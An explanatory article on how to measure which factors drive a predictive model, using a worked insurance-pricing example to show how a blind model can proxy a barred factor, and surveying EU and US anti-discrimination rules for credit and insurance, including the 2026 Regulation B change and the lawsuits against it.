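# Measuring which factors drive a predictive model, for scientific insight and for compliance with rules on permitted features

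## What it means for a model to use a factor

A predictive model is a function, usually fitted to records of past cases, that takes facts about a new case and returns an estimate, such as the chance that a tumour is malignant or the cost of insuring a driver. Sometimes the function is a short formula that anyone can read. In a large neural network, it is defined by millions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell by looking at them which facts the estimate depends on. The field that studies this question goes by several names, including interpretability, feature attribution and algorithmic auditing.

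A scientist who has a model that predicts which patients will respond to a drug wants to know what pattern it has picked up, because the pattern may be new to medicine. A compliance officer at a bank or an insurer has a model that already predicts well enough, and must show that it does not rely on race, sex, or the result of a genetic test. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) covers both cases by defining interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model, where "relevant" means that it gives a particular audience insight into its own problem. A measurement that is right for the scientist's question can be badly wrong for the compliance officer's.

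A *feature* is an input to a model, such as a column in a table. A *factor* is any property a person can name and care about, whether or not it is a feature. Bone density is a factor in a model that reads X-rays, although the model's only features are pixels. A *barred factor* is one that a rule forbids basing a decision on, and a *permitted feature* is an input that the rule allows. The obvious way to obey such a rule is to delete the column that records the barred factor before training, which gives a *blind model*.

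The *influence* of a factor is how much the model's output changes when the factor changes, under a stated rule for what else changes with it. The choice of rule decides most disputes about influence. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a yes-or-no version, in which an input x is influential on a function f(x, y) if, for some fixed value of the other inputs y, there are two values of x for which f gives different outputs.

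Nobody can change an applicant's race or sex to see what happens. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates the protected attribute from its observable traces, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home, which an experimenter can alter. Someone testing a model likewise can't change the factor itself, but can change the information about it in the model's inputs or internal representations.

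### Encoded or used

A model *encodes* a factor if someone can infer the factor from the model's internal state. It *uses* the factor if changing its information about the factor changes its output. A chest X-ray model, for example, may encode a patient's sex and still give the same diagnosis after someone erases that information.

Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends in four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly black. If the bank approves applicants only from the two white zip codes, it has inferred race from the address and acted on it. If it instead approves applicants from one white zip code and one black one, perhaps because both are suburbs, the address reveals just as much about race, but the approval rule is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues don't count this second case as using race. They point out that a definition that did would be too restrictive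 to enforce, because associations like the one between address and race are everywhere.

Encoding is common. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, researchers trained networks to detect disease, froze the layers that extract features from the image, and retrained the rest to predict demographic attributes. The frozen layers held significant information about age, race and sex in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. That is worrying, but it shows only that the networks could use this information to detect disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model actually uses such information.

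Research on language models gives a stronger reason for caution. The usual tool there is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a factor from another model's internal state. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes can reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that cannot use it for their task. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues instead removed a property and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove to a compliance officer that a model breaks the rules, or to a scientist that its predictions depend on the factor the probe found.

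### Influence on the model or cause in the world

A hospital's model might predict a much higher risk of death for a patient when a doctor has ordered a blood culture, even though ordering more cultures would not make anyone sicker. The order influences the prediction because doctors order cultures for patients who already look ill.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) point out in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that a model's inputs are causes of its predictions, whether or not the model captures causes in the world. This makes influence on a model fairly easy to study, because anyone with access can change an input, run the model again and compare the predictions. Causes in the world are harder to study. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a model that predicts which prisoners will reoffend on parole. A few runs are enough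 to learn what the model returns for a given set of inputs, but it would be very difficult to learn how many prisoners would reoffend if the board released them all, short of actually releasing them.

A compliance officer mostly needs to know how the model itself behaves, since a rule about decisions concerns what the decisions depend on. A scientist needs to know more than that, but Murdoch and colleagues state that interpretation techniques cannot verify whether a relationship is causal, because the techniques were not designed to distinguish causal from non-causal effects. They do accept that the relationships a model has learned can suggest possible causes to test by experiment.

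### One input alone or with its usual companions

To measure how weight influences a model's prediction, we might raise a person's recorded weight by twenty kilograms. We could leave their waist measurement unchanged or raise it by the amount that usually accompanies that much extra weight. These two ways of changing weight give different values for its influence.

If f is the model and x a value of feature i, the first way measures E[f | do(Xᵢ = x)], the average output after someone sets the feature to x and leaves the others as they were. The second measures E[f | Xᵢ = x], the average output among cases where the feature happens to equal x. Tschantz explains that the two can differ because observing a value also tells us about everything associated with it, while setting the value breaks those associations. If one fixes all of the model's inputs at once, the two averages are equal because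 nothing remains to infer.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that two ways of measuring influence can disagree about whether a model uses a factor. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The survey recorded body mass index, but the model did not take it as an input. When they changed one factor at a time and held the others fixed, body mass index had no influence, as must be true of any factor the model doesn't receive. When they let correlated factors change together, it had some influence, because it correlates with waist circumference and the other inputs.

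People disagree about whether that second result is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two positions as they arose over *Shapley values*, a way of dividing a prediction among features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended changing the input alone in almost all cases, because they thought the other way confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, replied in effect that changing one input alone tests the model on cases that never occur, such as a very heavy person with a very small waist, and can produce implausibly large influences when features are highly correlated.

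Chen and colleagues think the choice between changing one input alone and letting correlated inputs vary together depends on the purpose, and their two experiments support this reasonably well. In the first, a model predicted default on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, and hypothetical applicants tried to lower their predicted risk by moving their most influential features to the average. Risk fell much faster when they followed rankings based on changing one input alone, because the other rankings included features with little or no effect on the model. The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Rankings based on letting correlated genes vary together recovered more of the 40. Some of that advantage came from the type of model, which tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group. When Chen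 and colleagues switched to a type that spreads weight across the group, changing one input alone also spread the credit across it.

### A worked example: the insurer that deleted a column

An insurer has a barred factor D, which half of its customers have (D = 1) and half do not (D = 0). It also has one permitted feature, X. Among customers with D = 1, 80% have X = 1, and among the others 20% do. A customer's expected cost is

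$$100 + 50X + 100D.$$

So X has its own effect of 50, and D has its own effect of 100. The insurer deletes D and trains a model on X alone, with plenty of data. What price does the model learn?

The best prediction from X alone is the average cost of the customers who share that value of X. Because the two halves are equal in size, 80% of the customers with X = 1 have D = 1, and 20% of those with X = 0 do. Customers with X = 1 cost 250 if they have D and 150 if they do not. With X = 0 the costs are 200 and 100. Hence

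$$\text{price}(X=1) = 0.8 \times 250 + 0.2 \times 150 = 230,$$

$$\text{price}(X=0) = 0.2 \times 200 + 0.8 \times 100 = 120.$$

X now appears to be worth 110. Its own effect accounts for 50, and the other 60 is D's effect of 100 multiplied by the difference in how common D is with and without X (0.8 − 0.2). The price therefore still reflects D, even though the column for D was deleted.

| Customer | Share of customers | Expected cost | Blind price |
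|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1, X = 1 | 40% | 250 | 230 |
| D = 1, X = 0 | 10% | 200 | 120 |
| D = 0, X = 1 | 10% | 150 | 230 |
| D = 0, X = 0 | 40% | 100 | 120 |

The customers in the third row do not have D and cost 150, but they pay 230 because most people with the same X do have D.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula for the blind price, which it calls the "unawareness price". This is the full-information price averaged over D, with each value of D weighted by its probability given X. The weights introduce an inference about D, which requires neither a sophisticated algorithm nor intent. In the paper's example, smokers make 36 claims over 157 units of exposure, a rate of 0.229. An insurer that had never recorded gender would compute the same rate. But the rate is 0.241 for women who smoke and 0.167 for men who smoke, and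 women make up 85% of the smokers, so the 0.229 already reflects the gender mix.

A developer who trains the model well will still arrive at 110. Lindholm and colleagues note that the blind price has the smallest squared error of all prices that depend only on X, and it is right on average (175 per customer here, the same as the true cost). *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes the effect as a case of omitted-variable bias, in which leaving a variable out of a regression distorts the weights on the remaining variables.

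This happens only if X and D are associated and D helps to predict cost even when X is known. If half of the customers had D whatever their X, the blind prices would be 200 and 150, and the difference of 50 would be X's true effect. The model would also get X's effect right if D had no effect on cost. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues construct a portfolio in which one permitted feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the barred factor, yet the blind price and the full-information price are identical, because the barred factor adds nothing once the permitted features are known. A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is using a permitted feature as a stand-in for a barred one. Grabowicz and colleagues give a loan example in which zip code has no effect of its own on the interest rate. After the developer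 drops race, the model gives zip code a weight in proportion to its correlation with race, so all of zip code's apparent effect comes from race.

The example also shows why a claim about a variable's influence must specify what else changes with that variable. Each entry below is the change in price when the variable goes from 0 to 1.

| What changes | Model with X and D | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
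| X alone | 50 | 110 |
| X, with D as it usually accompanies X | 110 | 110 |
| D alone | 100 | 0 |
| D, with X as it usually accompanies D | 130 | 66 |

An insurer could truthfully report the 0, because D is not an input to the blind model and changing a customer's D alone leaves the price unchanged. Yet customers with D pay 66 more on average, and the gap would be 30 if the insurer charged only 50 for X. This can't be seen from the blind model's formula, 120 + 110X. Splitting the 110 into 50 for X itself and 60 for X as a proxy for D requires data on D, so measuring use takes more than reading a list of inputs. The insurer could use the same data to compute a price without proxying.

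### When a permitted feature is a proxy

A *proxy* is a permitted feature that carries information about a barred factor and stands in for it in the prediction. X is a proxy for D in the blind model by this definition. Other definitions are in use, and the differences matter to anyone who must pass a test.

The loosest definition of "proxy" requires only correlation, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses this definition. Tschantz distinguishes between what can stand in for something and what a model actually uses that way by comparing two sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first could be true even if a lender's model ignores zip codes. Tschantz treats "proxy discrimination" as a cluster of related concerns with no single correct definition.

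Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts definitions of a proxy into statistical, explanatory and intentional ones. One strict statistical definition, from Prince and Schwarcz, counts a feature as a proxy only if it would stop predicting the outcome once one controlled for the barred factor. Their example is a life insurer whose model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, which predicts claims only because members tend to carry the genes. Zip code would not count as a proxy for race under this definition, because it also correlates with wealth and income and so would still predict loan repayment after one controlled for race. Hellman objects that many people would still call it a proxy.

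Under explanatory definitions, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination produced its correlation with the barred trait. These definitions cover zip code, as Hellman observes, but probably miss the Facebook group, because its members join for comfort. Under an intentional definition, which Hellman finds in US constitutional law, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it to select people with the barred trait.

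These tests give different results for the insurer's X. It correlates with D, so it is a proxy in the loosest sense. Prince and Schwarcz would not count it as a proxy, because 50 of its 110 remains after controlling for D. An explanatory test would require the history behind the 80% and the 20%, which the example does not supply. The insurer passes the intentional test if all it did was delete a column and fit a model. The arithmetic is the same under every test, so whether the 60 is a violation depends on which test the rule applies.

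## What the rules forbid and what each rule asks a test to show

Some rules about barred factors restrict only a model's input columns, which a tester can check by reading a list. Others concern the model's decisions, which a tester has to compare across groups. A few depend on why a developer picked a feature, which no test of the model alone will reveal. The insurer from the worked example, which deleted the column for D and now charges 110 for X, would comply with some of these rules and break others with the same model.

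US lawyers divide most of these rules into two categories. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, including through a proxy adopted for that purpose. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

### Rules about what goes into the model

Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union may not charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. The ban is in Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113/EC. The directive originally let member states exempt insurers that had statistics showing that sex affected risk, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck out the exemption in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats.

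The basic test is to change the customer's recorded sex, leave everything else alone, and see whether the premium changes. A blind model passes automatically. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, insurers may use other features that correlate with sex only if they are true risk factors in their own right. In the Commission's example, motor insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight. If D in the worked example were sex, X would qualify as a risk factor in its own right because it has an effect of 50. The guidelines do not settle whether the insurer may charge 110 for it.

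US lenders work under a similar ban. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rules the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement it, protect applicants from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Of these, only age may be a variable in a credit scoring system, according to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A system that uses age must be statistically sound and must not count an elderly applicant's age against them. So a tester must measure the direction of age's influence as well as check the list of inputs. If age interacts with other features, that direction can differ between applicants, and an average over all applicants could hide a penalty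 for some of them.

California's car insurance rules go further and specify which factors insurers may use. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, premiums must depend on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in decreasing order of importance. Any other factor must matter less than these three, and the state's insurance commissioner must have approved it by regulation. Using an unapproved factor counts as unfair discrimination. The commissioner removed gender from the approved list starting in 2019.

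Under a closed list, a tester doesn't have to decide whether an unapproved feature is a proxy, because the insurer may not use it either way. But the phrase "in decreasing order of importance" requires someone to measure influence. As the previous section explained, mileage might matter more than driving record under one definition and less under another. California's regulations deal with this by prescribing how to calculate each factor's weight. The list doesn't protect against proxies among the approved factors, however, since an approved factor can carry as much information about race as a forbidden one.

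### Rules about proxies and outcomes

Colorado's legislature tried to write a definition that covers both proxies and outcomes. Its 2021 insurance statute concerns outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and the models that use them. Unfair discrimination under the statute includes using data that correlate with a protected class where the use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that class, and where that outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. A tester therefore needs to measure a correlation, a gap in outcomes, and how much of the gap the group's actual losses explain. (Colorado's insurance regulator later drafted numerical tolerances for such gaps.)

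In the worked example, customers with D pay 66 more on average than customers without D, and the insurer's average losses on them are 130 higher. On a plain reading of the Colorado definition, the insurer passes because the difference in losses is about twice the difference in price, even though 60 of the 110 it charges for X comes from using X as a proxy for D. A price can therefore satisfy a rule that compares price differences with loss differences and still violate a strict ban on proxies.

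New York's insurance regulator expects more explanation from insurers that use artificial intelligence or outside consumer data. Its Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which is guidance on existing law, says they should be able to establish that such data do not stand in for a protected class in a way that produces unlawful discrimination. An insurer first checks for disproportionate adverse effects. If it finds any, it looks for a legitimate explanation, and if it has one, it searches for a less discriminatory alternative that still meets its business needs. The circular also suggests finding the "drivers of disparity", the variables that cause the gap, and lists Shapley values, sensitivity analysis and regression coefficients as ways to do so. Few other official texts connect a legal question to named methods of measuring influence.

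Most of the difficulty is in finding an alternative. Suppose the insurer in the example added 50 for X instead of 110, charging customers with X 200 and the others 150. The gap between customers with and without D would shrink from 66 to 30, but the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of the typical pricing error, would rise from 40 to 50. Measurement can quantify this trade-off, but deciding whether the second model meets the business need as well as the first requires a judgement about how much accuracy a company must give up.

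### Duties to give reasons and to look for problems

A US lender that rejects an applicant must send a notice with the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. Regulation B's official commentary gives two ways to pick the reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods measure a feature's influence against a stated baseline, and they can yield different reasons for the same rejection.

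These notices do little to expose proxies, because a lender with a blind model could truthfully give X as the reason without telling the applicant anything about D.

In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a nondiscrimination rule that covers tools used to support decisions about patients, whether or not they are automated (45 CFR 92.210). Hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funds must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination. A hospital may still use these factors as inputs if doing so isn't discriminatory, so if it finds race in a formula for kidney function, for example, it would need to examine whether that use is discriminatory. The duty to identify tools covers only those with such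 inputs, though the general ban on discrimination applies to every tool. A hospital could therefore identify all the tools with these inputs and still miss an X-ray model that infers race from pixels.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Developers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. People significantly affected by certain decisions have a right to an explanation of the system's role. The Act as passed applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

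### What changed in US credit in 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also limited unequal outcomes. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulation before the CFPB existed, added an "effects test" in 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reprints the old and new wording. It was published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits described below. Under the old wording, a lender could break the law by using a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The practice was allowed if it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a way that had a less unequal effect.

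In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It issued the final rule without substantive changes on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply. Neutral criteria are unlawful only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and are, in the CFPB's words, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The CFPB explains that neutral policies may still violate the law as "proxies or pretexts" for discrimination.

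This changes what a tester has to look for. Under the effects test, an investigator first compared approval rates or prices across groups and, if the gap was large, asked the lender to justify it. A tester could do much of this without examining the model. Under the new wording, a gap does not itself establish a violation. Someone has to show that the model uses a particular feature as a proxy for a barred factor, and that the lender designed or applied the feature for that purpose. The evidence of purpose is in emails, meeting notes and records of which candidate features the developers tried and why they kept the ones they did.

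Measurement can still provide indirect evidence of intent. Under Prince and Schwarcz's strict definition, a lender's feature is a proxy for race only if it stops predicting default once one controls for race. The lender would probably struggle to explain why it wanted such a feature, while zip code would be much easier to defend. An industry group commenting on the rule made the related point that some evidence from disparate-impact cases could also help prove disparate treatment.

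How much it could help is unsettled. Industry groups asked the Bureau to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but the Bureau declined because it thought courts were better placed to decide. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep using what the industry calls "proxy analysis", saying that guidance on such matters would be too detailed for a regulation. The phrase has a different meaning here: lenders estimate applicants' race or sex, for instance from names and addresses, to check their own decisions. The lack of guidance is awkward because measuring proxies requires data on the barred factor, and Regulation B restricts what lenders may ask applicants about their protected characteristics.

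Regulation B lets a lender keep the results of a self-test privileged if the lender finds a likely violation and corrects it. But the test must create information that the lender's existing loan records don't contain, so a statistical study of old loan files would not qualify. The CFPB's overview of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists self-testing among its topics.

### The Bureau's reasons

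The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of ECOA. In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Court gave central importance to the Act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, which refers to the consequence of an action, whatever its motive. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the protected characteristics, which the Bureau reads as referring to motive.

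Opponents answered that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment law, and that Congress wrote ECOA shortly afterwards with *Griggs* in mind. A 1976 Senate report supports them by stating that courts may consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Bureau gives the report little weight against the statute's text, and notes that the *Griggs* court seems to have used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably.

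Section 805(a), another part of the Fair Housing Act, is a harder problem for the Bureau. It bans discrimination in property loans in words close to ECOA's and has no language about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau responds by citing a neighbouring exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. That exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could otherwise lead to liability, whereas ECOA's exemptions, such as the one for age in credit scoring, excuse only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The argument is reasonable, but the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it wrote the section, which makes the exemption weaker evidence of what the original words meant.

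Lower courts haven't settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding. Two others have found that it does, with little analysis of the text, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

As a matter of policy, the Bureau also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal outcomes will consider race when they design their policies, which the statute is supposed to prevent and which may be unconstitutional. It adds that such liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. Opponents complained that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race.

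### Proving intent when an algorithm set the weights

Many commenters told the CFPB that intentional discrimination is difficult to prove, especially for automated credit models. The CFPB replied that disparate-treatment law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, Congress chose that result. The legal argument about Congress's choice may well be right, but the reply doesn't explain how an investigator could prove intent when a lender uses an automated model.

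The insurer's extra charge of 60 for D in the worked example came from fitting the model; nobody chose it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, and that knowing about the effect isn't enough. If courts apply that standard to credit models, a lender that measured a similar extra charge and kept the model for its accuracy might not have the required intent.

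An older sentence in the commentary to Regulation B helps lenders by stating that credit scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid problems of disparate treatment. That is a fair description of a system that applies one formula to everyone, but it has no bearing on whether the formula has learned a proxy.

An investigator can still sometimes prove intent. A developer might write down that a feature is useful because it identifies an ethnic group, or might restore a feature after a colleague has shown that it has no other value. But such records exist only where people choose features deliberately. A lender that feeds thousands of columns to an algorithm and keeps whatever improves accuracy leaves much less evidence, and the rule gives the lender no reason to look closely itself.

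### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs are asking federal courts to throw out the rule. The first sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the Bureau failed to justify its reversal, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. The plaintiffs also argue that, without disparate-impact liability, a modeller's choice of data for an automated model can "bake in" earlier discrimination.

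Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, and they allege that they have already lost work as lenders respond to the rule. Both are interested parties, but their claims fit the expectation that lenders would pay for fewer outcome tests once the regulation stopped requiring good results on them. The alleged losses may also affect whether the case can proceed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) expects a dispute over standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury of their own. Standing is harder to establish for advocacy groups than for plaintiffs with a direct financial loss, and a court dismissed an earlier suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance for lack of standing in 2018. The lost contracts that the two companies allege look more like a traditional injury.

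The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Judge Beryl Howell has set a briefing schedule that ends on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. The blog predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, lists the changes they challenge: the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as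 widening the legal battle over the rule. Briefs are still due in the first case and the second is only weeks old, so lenders have to assume that the new wording applies.

In *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the Fifth Circuit appeals court to hold that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims at all. On 4 August 2026 the court upheld a judgment for the defendants on the disparate-impact claim. The Chamber's case summary (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that result but doesn't mention a ruling on whether ECOA allows such claims. The Chamber would probably have publicized a ruling in its favor on that question.

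### Outcomes still count in housing and in some states

A mortgage lender still needs to measure outcomes, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims. The Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans secured by one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that the claims rest on the statute and the Supreme Court's reading of it, so repealing the regulation would not abolish them. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims. That leaves enforcement largely to private plaintiffs and the states.

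State law matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act generally does not cover. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest in 2025 over its automated underwriting, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Place (2026) reported in September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, that California legislators had passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement of antidiscrimination law in lending and housing.

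New Jersey has gone furthest in specifying what a lender must prove. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025 that covers home lending as well as employment, housing, public accommodations and contracting. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block the rule. Romero (2026) summarises the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says a challenger can use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory method would have served its goal. The association believes federal law puts that burden on the challenger.

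If that account is accurate, a New Jersey lender needs to have documented a search for alternative models before anyone complains. The association argues that the safest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. It asks the court to strike down the rule on the grounds that it violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it.

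The association's argument conflates two uses of race data. Giving a model an applicant's race as an input plainly violates the federal ban. But a lender can instead train several race-blind models and use race data only to compare their results, in which case it treats every applicant by the same formula, whichever model it picks. The CFPB's constitutional concern extends to this second practice, at least where the lender changes its policy because of the comparison. New Jersey may therefore require a lender with customers there to run a comparison that, because of federal law, the lender's lawyers would prefer it not act on. The courts have not yet decided how far such a lender may go in acting on the results.

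| Type of rule | Example | Question for the test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an input | Sex in EU insurance premiums; race in US credit scores | Does the output change when only the barred input changes? | List of inputs; model runs with that input altered |
| Closed list of inputs | California car insurance | Is every feature approved, and do the mandatory ones rank in the required order? | List of features; weights calculated by the prescribed method |
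| Ban on intentional proxies | Regulation B since July 2026 | Does a permitted feature stand in for a barred factor, and did someone choose or apply it for that reason? | Data on the barred factor; records of how developers chose features |
| Ban on proxies with or without intent | New York's 2024 insurance circular | Do outside data stand in for a protected class and produce unlawful discrimination? | Data on the barred factor; analysis of which variables drive the gap |
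| Limit on unequal outcomes | Fair Housing Act; New Jersey's 2025 rule; Colorado's insurance statute | How large is the gap between groups, what justifies it, and (under housing law) would another model shrink it? | Outcomes by group; loss or default data; comparison with alternative models |
| Duty to give reasons | Rejection notices under Regulation B | Which features lowered this applicant's score the most? | Influence of each feature for one person, against a stated baseline |
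| Duty to look for problems | US health rule on decision tools; EU AI Act | Has the organisation checked its tools or data, and acted on what it found? | Inventory of tools and inputs; records of checks and corrections |

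## Measuring the influence of a factor that is one of the model's inputs

A lender that must name the features behind a rejection needs to measure how much each feature moved the score, and a biologist deciding which of a thousand genes to test first needs the same kind of measurement. Some methods need only one extra run of the model, while others require retraining it dozens of times. Their results mostly agree if the inputs are unrelated, but can differ sharply if the inputs are correlated.

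Suppose an auditor feeds complete customer records, including both X and D, to the insurer's blind model, 120 + 110X. D is then nominally an input, but its weight is zero. As before, half of the customers have X, half have D, and 80% of those with D also have X.

### Changing one input and running the model again

Take a case $x$, replace the value of feature $j$ with some other value $v$, leave the rest of the case alone, and run the model $f$ again. The influence of the change is

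$$f(v, x_{-j}) - f(x),$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the inputs except feature $j$. For a customer with X = 1 and D = 1, changing X to 0 lowers the price from 230 to 120. Changing D to 0 leaves it at 230.

The basic test for a ban on an input is to change only that input and see whether the model's output changes. A change in even one case proves that the model uses the input. Finding no change in one case is much weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because the input may affect the output only in combination with another one, so the tester has to repeat the test across many cases.

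Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, turn this into one figure for a whole classifier. They replace each case's value of the feature with a value drawn at random from the same column, and count how often the classification changes:

$$\iota_j = P\big[h(x) \neq h(u_j, x_{-j})\big].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $u_j$ is the random replacement. If the insurer labelled customers expensive when their price exceeded 200, replacing X at random would change the label for half of them, while replacing D at random would change it for none.

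### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A *partial dependence* curve shows how a model's average output varies with one feature over its whole range. To draw one, set the feature to a value $v$ in every record of a dataset, run the model on all $n$ altered records, average the outputs, and repeat for other values:

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j}).$$

For the insurer, the curve for X goes from 120 to 230, and the curve for D is flat at 175.

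The averaging can hide a penalty for some applicants. If a credit model's score rises with age for homeowners and falls just as steeply for an equal number of tenants, the averaged curve is flat. Plotting a separate curve for each applicant would reveal both slopes.

Partial dependence also relies on records that may be absurd. To find the height of the curve at an income of $200,000, the procedure gives that income to every 19-year-old in the file. *Accumulated local effects* avoid most of this by taking small steps. Cut the feature's range into narrow intervals with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots$. For each interval $k$, take only the $n_k$ records that fall inside it, move each one to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and average the difference in output. Adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve:

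$$\text{ALE}_j(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big].$$

Now the 19-year-olds affect the curve only at incomes that 19-year-olds actually have. But different parts of the curve are based on different people, so it doesn't describe what would happen to any one person whose income rose from one end of the curve to the other.

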